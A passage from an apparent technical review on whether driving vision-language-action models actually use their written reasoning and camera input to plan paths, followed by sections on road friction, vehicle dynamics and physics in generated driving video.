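Such an experiment would be practical at a small scale. SimLingo's training on driving data took 24 hours on eight GPUs, so most of the compute would go to pretraining the language models. However, small models might not learn enough physics from text to show an effect, so a negative result wouldn't rule one out in larger models.

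## Intervention experiments on whether reasoning and vision steer the car

A language model's knowledge of physics affects driving only if the planned path depends on it. Many driving models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they plan. The reasoning often sounds sensible, but in the car park trial two models explained their mistakes correctly and then repeated them. Researchers test whether the reasoning affects the path by changing the reasoning and checking whether the path changes. They can do the same with the camera images.

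### Why a good explanation proves little

Suppose a model writes "the light is red, so I will stop" and plans a path that ends at the stop line. The sentence may have caused the model to plan that path, but the model could also have planned it directly from the image of the light, or because the car was already slowing down. The sentence would then match the path without causing it. Rewarding a model for agreement between its words and its path, as DriveMA's training does, doesn't rule this out.

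To test whether a model's written reasoning affects the path it plans, researchers keep the pictures and the car's speed the same, replace the reasoning with "the light is green, so I will continue", and have the model plan again. If it does, the new path should cross the stop line.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests how much written reasoning and camera input affect the path planned by AutoVLA, a VLA that generates its reasoning before its path. When the written decision was to go left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. But when the researchers replaced the decision with a contrary one, the path moved by only 0.01 to 0.20 m on average, depending on how they produced the new text. Blanking the cameras moved it by 2.37 m. AutoVLA also receives a navigation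 instruction, which could influence both the written decision and the path and so explain why they usually agree.

These figures already leave out the effect of harmless rewording. A model may react to any change in its text, so for each scene the researchers calculated

effect of meaning = movement after the decision changes − movement after a paraphrase

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, show why such controls matter. They took a passage that a model called ORION had written while braking and inserted it when the model was on an empty simulated road. On average, ORION then planned to travel 0.44 m less over the next 3 s. Shuffling the words of the passage had almost the same effect (0.43 m), and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect (0.85 m). The text therefore influenced the path regardless of its meaning. Yet of the three models in the study, ORION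 had shown the closest match between its words and its actions.

Comparisons across models also show no sign of a link between reasoning and planning. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models what made a car behave as it did and what would happen if the scene changed. The correlation between a model's accuracy on these questions and the error in its planned paths was −0.1.

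### Removing inputs one at a time

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, did the most detailed study of what a driving model's predicted path depends on. They built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 samples from recordings of real driving. Each sample has images from eight cameras and text giving the car's speed and direction, its movements over the past 3 s and the next point on its route. The model writes its reasoning and then predicts the car's positions and speeds for the next 3 s. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning used in training, and was given accurate data about the scene and the path the human driver went on to take.

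The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, with different inputs or the reasoning removed. They then tested each version on 14 types of scene, with 200 scenes per type. The closed-loop score is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user, leaves the road or makes hardly any progress. Otherwise it depends on direction of travel, time to collision, speed limits, progress and comfort. The table gives the results at a 3 s horizon.

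| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, reasoning and all text | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| No pictures or reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Reasoning, but no history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Reasoning, but no history or current speed | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| Reasoning, but no history, current speed or route | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |
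| No driving training | 31.50 | 36.99 | 9.87% |

The version without pictures drove about as well as the full version. The full version had slightly fewer collisions, a difference of around ten scenes out of 2,800. A second model, LLaVA-1.6, also did no worse without pictures and reasoning.

Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't determine the plan, which they call the *Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis*. After further training that rewarded accurate paths, the reasoning still didn't determine the plan, and the model's closed-loop score was 91.74.

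Manalu and colleagues object that comparisons like these show whether learning to write reasoning improves planning, but not whether a particular trained model uses the reasoning it writes. Song's team also edited the inputs of their trained model. Its closed-loop score was 92.27 when they gave it pictures from a contradictory scene, and 92.17 when they replaced its written decision with an incompatible one from another scene. They report only the scores for these edits, so the paths may have changed in ways that didn't affect the score, but a model that followed the wrong decisions should have lost far more than 0.2 points.

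The fall to 79.19 is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the blind version's score. Taking away the speed would hurt any planner, even one that reasoned perfectly, because all the pictures in a sample come from the same moment and can't show how fast the car is moving. In 3 s, a car covers 15 m at 5 m/s and 45 m at 15 m/s. The blind version's score shows that pictures added nothing once the model knew its speed, history and route.

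The researchers also measured *attention*, the weight a model gives each part of its input as it writes. When the model wrote its path, its last layer gave 1.8% of the weight to the pictures, 27% to the text about the car's motion and route, and 19% to the reasoning. These figures support their claim about pictures more than their claim about reasoning. In the middle layers, the reasoning received slightly more weight than the text about motion and route (21% against 18%).

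### Imitating inertia

A blind model can score well because a car's next few seconds usually resemble its last few. In one of DriveMind's samples, a car on a gentle left-hand curve is moving forwards at 3.71 m/s and to the right at 0.10 m/s. If it kept this velocity for 3 s, it would end up 11.1 m ahead and 0.3 m to the right. The human driver ended up 9.8 m ahead and 1.9 m to the left, about 2.6 m from that prediction.

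The history improves the prediction. One second earlier, the car was moving to the right at 0.45 m/s, so its sideways velocity has changed by 0.35 m/s towards the left. If that continues, the sideways movement over 3 s is

−0.10 × 3 + ½ × 0.35 × 3² ≈ 1.3 m to the left

Doing the same for the forward motion reduces the total error to about 1.3 m. The trained models' average error at 3 s was about 1.0 m. On this sample, two basic physics equations therefore come close to the trained models' accuracy without using an image or any reasoning about the scene.

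This shortcut imitates inertia, as described by Newton's first law. But a driver also has to decide when to apply a force by braking or steering, based on what is in the scene.

The history also reflects what the human driver saw. If the driver noticed a pedestrian two seconds ago and began to brake, the recorded speeds are already falling, and a model that extends the slowdown will stop without having seen the pedestrian. In scenes where the car was waiting for a pedestrian to cross, the blind version had a closed-loop score of 95.06, compared with 95.27 for the full version.

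Researchers call the car's own speed, acceleration, heading and recent path its *ego state*. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) drew attention to ego state as a shortcut before most driving VLAs existed. In an open-loop test, a rule that kept the car going straight at its current speed did surprisingly well. Established planners matched Ego-MLP, a small network that plans from the ego state, only when they received the ego state too.

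How well the shortcut works depends on the test. In *GridDriver*, Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) compared their driving model with simple baselines. On nuScenes, where cars often keep the same speed and direction, the average path error was 0.61 m for constant velocity, 0.32 m for Ego-MLP and 0.33 m for GridDriver. On the NAVSIM planning test, constant velocity scored 20.7 out of 100 and GridDriver scored 87.9. Constant velocity kept the car on the road in 57.8% of NAVSIM's scenes.

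### A false sideways speed

Song and colleagues also devised a test of the shortcut that requires no training. They left the pictures alone and added a small sideways velocity to the text, equal to a fraction δ of the car's speed v. They then measured how far the end of the planned path moved and compared this with how far the false velocity alone would carry the car in the planning time T:

ratio = movement of the endpoint ÷ (δ × v × T)

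For a car travelling at 10 m/s with δ = 0.1, the false velocity is 1 m/s, or 3 m over 3 s. A ratio of 0 means the change had no effect on the path, and a ratio of 1 means the path shifted by the full 3 m.

The model trained with both reasoning and rewards overreacted. At δ = 0.02 the endpoint moved by 0.55 m on average, a ratio of 1.00. At δ = 0.1 it moved by 5.89 m, which is more than the width of a traffic lane, for a ratio of 2.17. GPT-4o, which was not trained on DriveMind, moved its endpoint by 2.55 m at δ = 0.1, a ratio of 1.35. It correctly wrote that the car was moving straight along its lane, but its path followed the false velocity.

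In a related test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's history, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre changed direction too, but in every sample they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the original direction. They also rewarded the model for mentioning the lights, signs and road users that were present. It learned to mention most of them, but at δ = 0.1 its endpoint still moved by 5.77 m.

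Following the false velocity is not always a mistake, because a still picture can't show whether a car is moving sideways. Song and colleagues nevertheless assume that a model that looked at the scene would correct for it. On a straight road, a sideways speed of a tenth of the forward speed means the car is sliding at about 6°. Someone who understood tyres would suspect either a skid or a faulty sensor, and might reasonably plan for the skid. The ratios above 2 are harder to defend. In ordinary driving, where the tyres grip, sideways velocity occurs mostly in turns, so the model may have treated the false reading as the start of a turn.

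The test shows that the path depends heavily on the reported motion, and that the written reasoning can stay the same while the path changes. A model with a proper video of the road might not make the same error.

### Short tests and small models

DriveMind's scores cover only the next 3 s. Full braking from 50 km/h takes about 2 s on a dry road with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.7 but about 14 s on ice with μ = 0.1. A 3 s test on ice would cover only the beginning of the stop, and a collision caused by braking too late might happen after the test ended.

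The other road users repeat their recorded movements, so none of them brakes or gives way for the car. None of the eight parts of the closed-loop score measures whether the car ran a red light. Over a longer drive, the car's history would come from the model's own decisions instead of a human's, so it would no longer contain clues about what a human had seen, and a blind model could hardly keep up its score.

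On the seven scene types that Song and colleagues class as hard, such as turns and lane changes, the blind version scored 88.84 and the full version 88.56, so easy scenes don't explain the result. But the models they trained were small by current standards. The only large model they tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, and they gave it the false-velocity test without repeating the main comparison. DriveMind shows that a small model can learn to plan without using its reasoning, and that standard scores won't reveal this. Experiments that edit other models' reasoning have had mixed results on whether they do the same.

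### Models whose words do move the path

GridDriver is a clear counterexample. It combines six camera views into a top-down map of the car's surroundings and passes this to a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, which can write a short explanation before it plans. Winter and colleagues edited these explanations on nuScenes scenes and compared the new paths with those planned after no text or neutral text. The table shows the change in length of the 3 s planned path, for versions with and without the ego state as a direct input to the planner.

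| Text inserted | Scenes | With ego state | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian warning, pedestrian present | 578 | −0.46 m | −0.78 m |
| Pedestrian warning, no pedestrian | 2,113 | −0.49 m | −0.74 m |
| Stopped-car warning | 2,691 | −0.56 m | −0.84 m |
| "Road ahead is free", road free | 493 | +0.64 m | +0.39 m |
| "Road ahead is free", road blocked | 386 | +0.55 m | +0.21 m |
| Generic sentence, car stopped | 879 | +0.96 m | +1.10 m |

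Warnings shortened the path and reassurance lengthened it, as their meaning would suggest. But a warning had almost the same effect whether or not there was a pedestrian, and the model planned to move further towards a blocked road when given text saying the road was clear. A generic sentence also moved a stopped car forward. Winter's team suspect that explanations in the training data often accompanied a car setting off.

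Reversing a "turn left" or "turn right" instruction also shifted the path towards the newly instructed side, by 0.65 m with the ego state and 0.52 m without it. Telling the model to turn where there was no junction shifted the path by only about 0.12 m, so the road layout limited the effect of a false instruction.

The average effects are small in physical terms. Shortening a 3 s path by half a metre takes a steady deceleration of

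2 × 0.5 ÷ 3² ≈ 0.11 m/s²

while emergency braking on a dry road reaches almost 7 m/s². A driver who responded to a pedestrian warning this gently would hardly have braked at all, though the average may hide much larger responses in some scenes.

Small changes to each plan can add up when the car follows them. Nguyen and colleagues inserted a false warning about a car into the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a larger driving VLA, as it drove on an empty simulated road. In the open-loop version, the warning shortened the planned distance over 2 s by 0.39 m. In the closed-loop version, with the warning repeated at every step, the car had travelled 2.1 m less after 2 s and 20.1 m less after 5.9 s. Each new plan began from a lower speed, which probably led the model to plan less movement again. GridDriver's figures are all open-loop, so they may understate how much its words would affect a car that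 followed its plans.

The simulator's pictures differed from the real ones Alpamayo was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues think this weakened its vision and made it rely more on the text. On recordings of real roads, Manalu's team found that contrary decisions in the text moved Alpamayo 1.5's path only 14% to 19% as much as blanking its cameras did.

Alpamayo's written reasoning could also be a poor guide to its path. In 155 scenes the reasoning described going left or right, but the path ended on that side in only 71 of them. Some of the mismatches may come from how direction was measured, since a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started. But at the median, the paths with "left" in their reasoning and those with "right" ended only 0.01 m apart.

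Training a model to reason about causes doesn't necessarily make it respond to the causes in the scene. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained small VLMs on videos of road accidents. Some learned to first write about what would have prevented the accident, then choose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. With this reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL 3B mostly became more cautious. It chose correctly more often when it should have stopped (45.7%, up from 21.7%) but less often when it should have kept going (45.1%, down from 59.3%). Hiding the object that caused an accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one, whereas people changed their decisions only when the cause was hidden.

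### Checking a path against stated facts

If a planner doesn't reliably use what a language model writes, other software can enforce it. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026), the planner, Drive-JEPA, proposes 32 paths from camera images and ranks them without using language. A VLM with 8 billion parameters writes a fact sheet about the same scene, listing the state of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the positions and speeds of other road users, and the *free distance*, which is how far the car can go before it has to stop.

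Fixed rules then reject any path that contradicts the sheet. The car must stay within the stated width of free road (plus a small margin), keep at least 0.5 m from other road users, avoid oncoming lanes, stop before the line at a red light, and go no more than 3 m beyond the free distance. The planner uses its highest-ranked remaining path, or its original choice if the rules reject every path.

The researchers compared this check with two learned components given the same facts. One re-ranked the planner's paths, and the other was a retrained version of the planner's final stage. The test, navhard, consists of difficult real scenes and simulated follow-ups to them. The table gives scores out of 100 and 95% confidence intervals.

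| How the system used the facts | Score | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 41.2 | | |
| Rule-based check, VLM's facts | 43.6 | +2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | No check |
| | | +2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) | Matched control |
| Rule-based check, exact facts | 45.6 | +4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) | No check |
| | | +3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) | Matched control |
| Given to the re-ranking component | 35.5 | −1.1 (−2.9 to 0.6) | Re-ranker without facts |
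| Given to the retrained stage | 39.4 | −1.4 (−3.4 to 0.6) | Retrained stage without facts |

The matched control changes the path in the same scenes as the check, but it switches to the planner's next-best path without using any facts. This control is needed because the planner does badly in many of these scenes, so almost any change might help. The check beat the control by 2.0 points, but the interval includes zero, so the gain may not have come from the facts. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the margin was 3.6 points and clearly above zero. Correct facts can therefore improve driving if something forces the planner's path to agree with them.

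The two learned components did not detectably benefit from the facts. Removing the facts changed the re-ranker's choice in more than a third of scenes, so it did use them, but its choices were no better with them. Both components scored below the original planner even without the facts, so a better-designed component might still benefit.

The VLM's facts were often wrong. In real scenes not used in training, it detected only 65% of red lights. In scenes where the car had to stop, its estimate of the free distance was within 2 m of the true value 72% of the time, and 20% of the time its output described the way as clear. The typical error in free distance was only 1 m, but some very large errors raised the mean to 11.9 m, which is most of the braking distance from 50 km/h on a dry road.

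Every change has a stated reason, so an engineer can look up why the car stopped, but that reason may be false. The check changed the path in 1,221 scenes, and the simulator confirmed the stated problem in only 40% of them. More training on the VLM's most common errors made it more accurate about lights, stop lines and distant vehicles, but the gain from the check fell from 2.4 points to 1.2.

Jain and colleagues also built a stronger planner, which scored 51.8 on navhard without using any stated facts. Adding a limit based on the free distance raised that score by 0.3, well within the margin of error. On ordinary scenes, the limit lowered the score by 2.0 and often shortened a path that was already safe.

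### Getting friction into the plan

None of these experiments changed a statement about how slippery the road was. Jain's fact sheet has no entry for friction, and a hazard missing from the sheet can't affect driving decisions. Friction would be simple to add. The VLM would output a friction coefficient, and the check would reject any speed at which the total stopping distance exceeded the free distance.

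Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h with 60 m free ahead and the same 1.5 s reaction time as in the earlier examples. On a dry road with μ = 0.7, it needs 35 m to stop, so the check leaves its speed unchanged. If the VLM infers from the air temperature and the shiny surface that μ could be as low as 0.1, the car needs 119 m, and the check would slow it to about 34 km/h. What the VLM had read about ice would then change the car's speed by an amount determined by the physics. But if the VLM mistook the ice for wet asphalt and stated μ = 0.5, the check would let the car continue at 50 km/h.

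The alternative is to train the planner to depend on its own reasoning. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a second model to judge whether a planner's reasoning fits the scene, whether each step follows from the last and whether the path fits the reasoning. They then trained the planner using these judgements as rewards. Afterwards, it responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model when they altered rare scenes, for example by removing an obstruction from the road. They acknowledge that a planner could earn these rewards without using its reasoning to compute its path.

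Training a model to drive can also make it lose some of the knowledge that its reasoning is meant to supply. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with the general-purpose VLMs that share their language models. The driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on causal questions. Alpamayo 1.5 had the largest gap, but answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong, which may explain part of it.

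Researchers could test either design by changing "dry" to "icy" in the reasoning while keeping the pictures and speed the same. A car stopping from 50 km/h should then start braking 98 m before the line instead of 14 m. If the braking point moved by only half a metre, about as much as GridDriver's path changed after a pedestrian warning, the car would slide more than 80 m past the line on ice.

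## Experiments on friction, vehicle dynamics and learned simulators

A planner that responds correctly to the word "icy" still needs evidence that the road is icy. A camera can show that a road is wet or shiny, but not its friction coefficient (μ). The car can estimate μ only from wheel slip and acceleration as its tyres push against the road, when it is already on that surface.

Two simulators from 2026 illustrate how imprecisely the words "wet asphalt" specify the friction coefficient, μ. *VehDyn* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) sets μ to 0.85 for dry asphalt and 0.70 for wet. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) calculates μ from the road's texture and water depth. At 50 km/h, its ordinary asphalt has a μ of about 1.1 when dry and 0.86 under half a millimetre of water. Under a full millimetre, the tyre floats on the water and μ drops almost to zero. A system predicting grip from camera images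 would therefore have to distinguish half a millimetre of water from a whole one. Real tyres do aquaplane, but the depth at which grip disappears is uncertain because Zhu's team haven't checked these values against measured braking.

### The friction circle

The stopping-distance formula assumes that the car is travelling in a straight line. In a bend, the tyres also have to push the car sideways, and both pushes draw on the same grip. If a_x is the acceleration or braking along the road and a_y is the sideways acceleration, then

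√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg

The allowed combinations of a_x and a_y fill a circle of radius μg when plotted, so engineers call this limit the *friction circle*.

Suppose a car enters a bend with a radius of 30 m at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. Staying in the bend takes a sideways acceleration of

v²/r = 13.9² ÷ 30 ≈ 6.4 m/s²

On a dry road with μ = 0.7, the tyres can supply 6.87 m/s² in total. That leaves √(6.87² − 6.43²) ≈ 2.4 m/s² for braking, about a third of what the car would have on a straight road. The table gives the same calculation for lower speeds and a more slippery road.

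| Speed in the bend | Needed for cornering | Left for braking, μ = 0.7 | Left for braking, μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 6.4 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² | None, the car slides |
| 40 km/h | 4.1 m/s² | 5.5 m/s² | None, the car slides |
| 30 km/h | 2.3 m/s² | 6.5 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² |

With μ = 0.4, the car can't follow the bend at speeds above √(μgr), which is about 39 km/h. On ice with μ = 0.1, the limit is about 20 km/h.

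Braking gets easier as the car slows, because cornering then needs less of the grip. If the driver uses all the available grip at every moment, the braking distance in the bend is

(r/2) × arcsin(v²/(μgr)) ≈ 18 m

where the arcsine is in radians. On a straight road with the same grip, it is 14 m. (The circle treats the car as a single block. In a real car each tyre has its own limit, which changes as braking shifts weight towards the front wheels.)

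A model that has read about vehicle dynamics could do this calculation, but only if it had a value for μ.

### What the car can measure

A car's own sensors can narrow the range of possible values. One clue is wheel slip, which engineers express as

slip = (car's speed − speed of the tyre's surface) ÷ car's speed

If the car is travelling at 13.9 m/s and the tyre's surface is moving at 12.5 m/s, the slip is 10%. An accelerometer measures the car's deceleration, which also helps in estimating the friction coefficient, μ. If the car brakes on a level road with deceleration a, μ must be at least a/g, so braking at 3 m/s² without sliding shows that μ is at least 0.31. If the wheels start to lock when the car is slowing at only 1 m/s², μ is about 0.1.

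| Signal | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The type of surface, including changes ahead | How much grip the surface has |
| Air temperature, forecast or written warning | Whether ice is likely | Whether there is ice on this stretch of road |
| Wheel speeds and the car's speed | Whether a tyre is close to sliding | The grip available in gentle driving, or further ahead |
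| Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation | The least grip the road can have | How much more grip is available |
| Forces at each wheel | How close each tyre is to its limit, if μ is known | The limit itself, until a tyre slips |

To confirm by braking that the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.5, a car has to brake at 4.9 m/s², which is hard enough to alarm passengers and anyone driving close behind. A gentle test at 1 m/s² can only rule out values below about 0.1. Both tests apply only to the road under the tyres, so they can't show whether a bridge ahead is icy.

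Researchers working on conventional control have tried to combine camera images of the road ahead with measurements of the car's motion. According to *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing* (2026), estimators that rely on the car's motion detect a change in friction only after the car has begun to deviate. A camera can detect the change earlier, but a large vision network may process the image too slowly to preserve that advantage. The paper's vision software estimates the probability of each surface type and converts these probabilities into an expected friction value. A second program uses that value as its starting guess when it learns the tyres' behaviour from the car's motion.

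The expected value of the friction coefficient μ is a reasonable starting guess, but it can be dangerous to rely on without refining it. If there is an 80% chance of wet asphalt with μ = 0.5 and a 20% chance of ice with μ = 0.1, the expected value is 0.42. A car using this figure would allow 23 m to brake from 50 km/h, but would need 98 m on ice.

Other methods learn from the car's sensors alone. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (2026) sorts roads into two classes while the car is cruising, which is when friction is hardest to measure. The class narrows the range of possible friction values but doesn't give a specific one. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) deals with cars that spend much of their time near the limit of grip, where friction is easier to measure. Ojala cites a 2023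 study that used a transformer to estimate the maximum friction from onboard sensors. In *SPLIT* (2026), the control software instead learns how a car's actual motion differs from the predictions of a conventional vehicle model.

None of these methods requires text about ice. A language model could still contribute knowledge, such as that bridges freeze first, which would justify slowing down before any wheel slips. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a similar division of labour, with a VLM adapting the car's safety margins to its surroundings.

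### Giving a language model the state of the motor

Most driving models receive little of this information. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists speed, acceleration, steering angle, rate of turning and indicator status as typical inputs about the car, but not wheel slip. A model could detect that the car was slowing less than expected, but only if it also received data on how hard the brakes were applied.

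Standard tests give designers little reason to add more inputs. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), removing the ego state (the car's own speed and motion) lowered a driving model's planning score by only 0.6 points from 86.8. Blurring the camera images also lowered the score by 0.6 points more without the ego state than with it, so the ego state may have partly made up for poor vision. These scores measure how useful the inputs were on that test, not on roads where the tyres slide.

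*EVLA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave a VLM information about an electric car's motor and battery. The model, called the Electro-Visual-Language Assistant, receives camera images, a written question and readings including the motor's torque and speed, the battery's charge and power, and the temperatures of the motor and its electronics. One part of the model combines these inputs. Another identifies the relevant limits, such as the maximum torque at the current motor speed, and checks whether possible actions stay within them. The model then answers the question and can suggest settings such as a target deceleration.

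During training, the model also learned to predict the car's future state and to match expert control settings. The researchers then tested it on 15,480 DriveLM-nuScenes questions about road scenes. The table compares it with LLaVA, a general VLM that they trained on driving questions.

| Type of question | LLaVA | EVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as what an object is | 0.815 | 0.880 |
| Prediction | 0.705 | 0.825 |
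| Planning | 0.668 | 0.790 |
| Overall | 0.768 | 0.855 |

Liu's team attribute the improvement to the motor readings and the structured reasoning. But a motor's torque can't help a model recognise a white truck, so the higher perception score suggests that something else contributed. EVLA trained on additional data and for twice as many passes as LLaVA. The version that Liu's team present as EVLA without motor readings or structured reasoning has the same scores as LLaVA in every category they report for both, so it seems to be the same model with the shorter training. Even when EVLA learned only from the written answers, without the extra training on car states and controls, it scored 0.801, achieving more than a third of the overall gain.

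The motor and battery data were simulated or synthesised, and the test only involved answering questions. EVLA took about two seconds per question on the researchers' hardware, which is a long delay in traffic.

The design could still be useful for judging grip. An electric car's motor speed shows how fast the driven wheels are turning, so a sudden rise without a matching acceleration of the car would reveal wheelspin, a sign of a slippery road. Liu and his co-authors used the readings mainly to save energy and did not test whether the model could detect a loss of grip.

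### Practice on slippery simulated roads

SceneFactory tests how much information about friction helps a simulated driver. The drivers are small neural networks that use no language and learn by practice, through reinforcement learning. Zhu and his co-authors built hundreds of simulated worlds from recorded road layouts and filled them with cars that have suspension, turning wheels and tyre friction. The drivers control the throttle, brake and steering directly.

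The researchers first compared this simulator with a kinematic bicycle model, which assumes the vehicle doesn't slide. The same kind of model supplied paths for SimLingo's training. A driver trained on the bicycle model reached its goal every time in that model but only 47.3% of the time with full physics. A driver trained with full physics reached its goal 80.1% of the time there and 99.5% of the time in the bicycle model.

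The roads were dry, so this result shows that a model can fail to control a realistic car even when grip is plentiful. Zhu's team attribute the failure to the missing sideways slip and suspension, but the simulated cars also differed in how their steering and motors responded. The 99.5% figure is less impressive than it looks, because cars could still count as successful after a collision, and 48.2% of the cars in that test collided with another vehicle.

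The friction experiment compared a driver trained only on dry roads with one trained in wet conditions in 10% of its worlds. The second driver also received the surface type and water depth as numbers, which no ordinary car can measure precisely. Both drivers then controlled 624 cars on 64 unfamiliar road layouts. The last two columns show the hardest braking each car would have needed at any moment to avoid hitting another, averaged over all the cars.

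| Road | Reached goal, varied friction | Reached goal, dry only | Braking needed, varied friction | Braking needed, dry only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, μ = 1.1 | 77.2% | 77.9% | 37.1 m/s² | 50.2 m/s² |
| Moderately wet, μ = 0.86 | 77.9% | 78.0% | 27.8 m/s² | 58.7 m/s² |
| Very wet, μ = 0.001 | 8.2% | 8.0% | 0.93 m/s² | 0.99 m/s² |

Training with varied friction made almost no difference to how often cars reached their goals. Zhu and his co-authors suggest that the driver had too little practice in the wet, but the choice of roads may explain more of the result. The simulator caps the ground's friction value at 1.0 and uses the lower of that and the tyre's value, so the dry road's effective friction coefficient (μ) was at most 1.0. Braking from 50 km/h takes about 10 m with μ = 1.0 and 11 m with μ = 0.86, so the driver had little reason to adapt to the difference. With μ = 0.001 it takes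 almost 10 km, and knowing μ would not help. The experiment did not test the range from about 0.1 to 0.5, where knowing μ would matter most.

The braking figures are harder to interpret. They come from the formula

deceleration needed = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

A car closing at 5 m/s on another that is half a metre away would need to brake at 25 m/s². That is more than twice what the tyres could achieve on any of these roads, so averages of 28 to 59 m/s² mostly reflect moments when cars almost touched or had already collided. These averages don't measure how hard the cars braked. Zhu's team interpret the lower figure on the wet road as a sign of gentler braking, but it is better evidence that the driver trained on varied friction avoided close calls. That driver also had the lower figure on the dry road, so part of the difference may be unrelated to friction.

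It is also unclear whether that driver's tyres lost any grip during training. According to one appendix, the wet worlds differed only in the numbers the driver received, but according to another, the simulator also changed the friction of each car's tyres. If the first account is right, the driver had no reason to connect the numbers with grip.

### Braking and changing lanes in generated video

Some car manufacturers use video world models to develop driving software. In principle, such a model could learn from video how much further a car slides on a wet road. But the orbit experiments described earlier showed that a model can predict motion almost perfectly without learning a usable force law.

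VehDyn, a benchmark that tests this for cars, combines pictures from the CARLA simulator with vehicle motion calculated by CarSim, engineering software that models tyre forces, suspension and shifts in weight. Wang's team recorded emergency stops and lane changes to the left and right. They used five vehicles, four speeds from 20 to 108 km/h and four surfaces, from dry asphalt (μ = 0.85) to wet stone (μ = 0.50), and repeated each combination in different places and lighting.

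Twelve models then generated five-second videos. Five were general video models, three were physical world models for robots and vehicles, and four were models for driving. All but one had further training on VehDyn's recordings. Software estimated the vehicle's motion from each generated video and compared it with the recorded motion.

One measure applied the friction circle to each moment of the manoeuvre. A moment passed if

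√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg + 0.5 m/s²

with the extra 0.5 allowing for measurement error. This check can't detect a model that ignores the road. From 72 km/h, full braking takes 24 m on dry asphalt and 41 m on wet stone. A video in which the car always takes 41 m would pass on both surfaces, although the model hadn't responded to the change at all.

Wang's team therefore also compared pairs of videos that differed only in vehicle, speed or surface. They checked whether quantities such as braking distance changed in the right direction and by the right amount. A trend score measured whether the results were in the right order across several conditions, with 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 for no relation. The table shows the rank for all measures combined and some of the separate scores.

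| Video | Type of model | Rank | Within friction circle | Right direction | Trend score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | n/a | n/a | 90% | 72% | 0.80 |
| DrivingWorld | Driving | 1 | 69% | 71% | 0.82 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | Physical | 2 | 59% | 65% | 0.75 |
| LTX-Video 2.5 | General | 3 | 69% | 56% | 0.54 |
| GEM | Driving | 4 | 55% | 62% | 0.77 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, no further training | Physical | 5 | 60% | 58% | 0.54 |
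| CogVideoX 1.5 | General | 6 | 74% | 58% | 0.57 |
| Epona | Driving | 11 | 39% | 67% | 0.84 |

The original recordings also fell short of a perfect score, even though CarSim had calculated their motion. Estimating motion from video introduces errors, so a model that scores 71% for direction is about as good as the method can detect.

CogVideoX stayed within the friction circle most often but responded poorly to changed conditions. Epona responded well to changed conditions, with results in the right order, but its motion often required more grip than the road had. No type of model was consistently best. The driving models came 1st, 4th, 8th and 11th, and the physical models 2nd, 5th and 10th. Visual quality was also a poor guide to physical accuracy, since the four driving models took the last four places for visual quality.

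DrivingWorld's lead needs a large qualification because the driving models received the vehicle's recorded path or position at each moment, while the others received only the first picture and a written caption. A path recorded on wet stone already includes the longer stop, so a driving model could respond correctly just by following it. Cosmos 3 Nano received no such data, and its trend score rose from 0.54 to 0.75 after further training, which is better evidence that a model can learn how a vehicle responds to different conditions. However, its videos stayed within the friction circle no more often than before the training.

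Even this improvement may have little to do with friction. Wang's team combined the results for changes in vehicle, speed and surface, so a model could do well by learning that faster cars take longer to stop. The models also probably saw the test combinations of vehicle, speed and surface in training, because each combination had ten recordings and the researchers split the data by recording. The most slippery surface had a μ of 0.50, so the test included no surface as slippery as ice or packed snow.

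### Written physics as a guide for video

The captions in VehDyn name the vehicle, speed and surface, but Wang's team told the captioning model to leave out physical laws. *Physis-Lang* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether adding written physics to captions makes generated video more realistic. A language model expands each caption with the causes, physical laws and effects involved. For a stone placed on a pool of water, the added text explains that the stone's weight exceeds the upward force of the water. A second text describes what the video model should avoid, such as the stone floating.

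To improve these descriptions, the researchers had one AI model write them, a second check each claim against the video and a third revise the first model's instructions. After nine rounds, a score combining accuracy and completeness had risen from 79 to 88 out of 100. The researchers then trained several video models on 183,000 videos with such descriptions.

Cosmos 3 Nano's results on PhyGenBench, a test of force, light, heat and materials, show the effect of the text separately from the effect of training.

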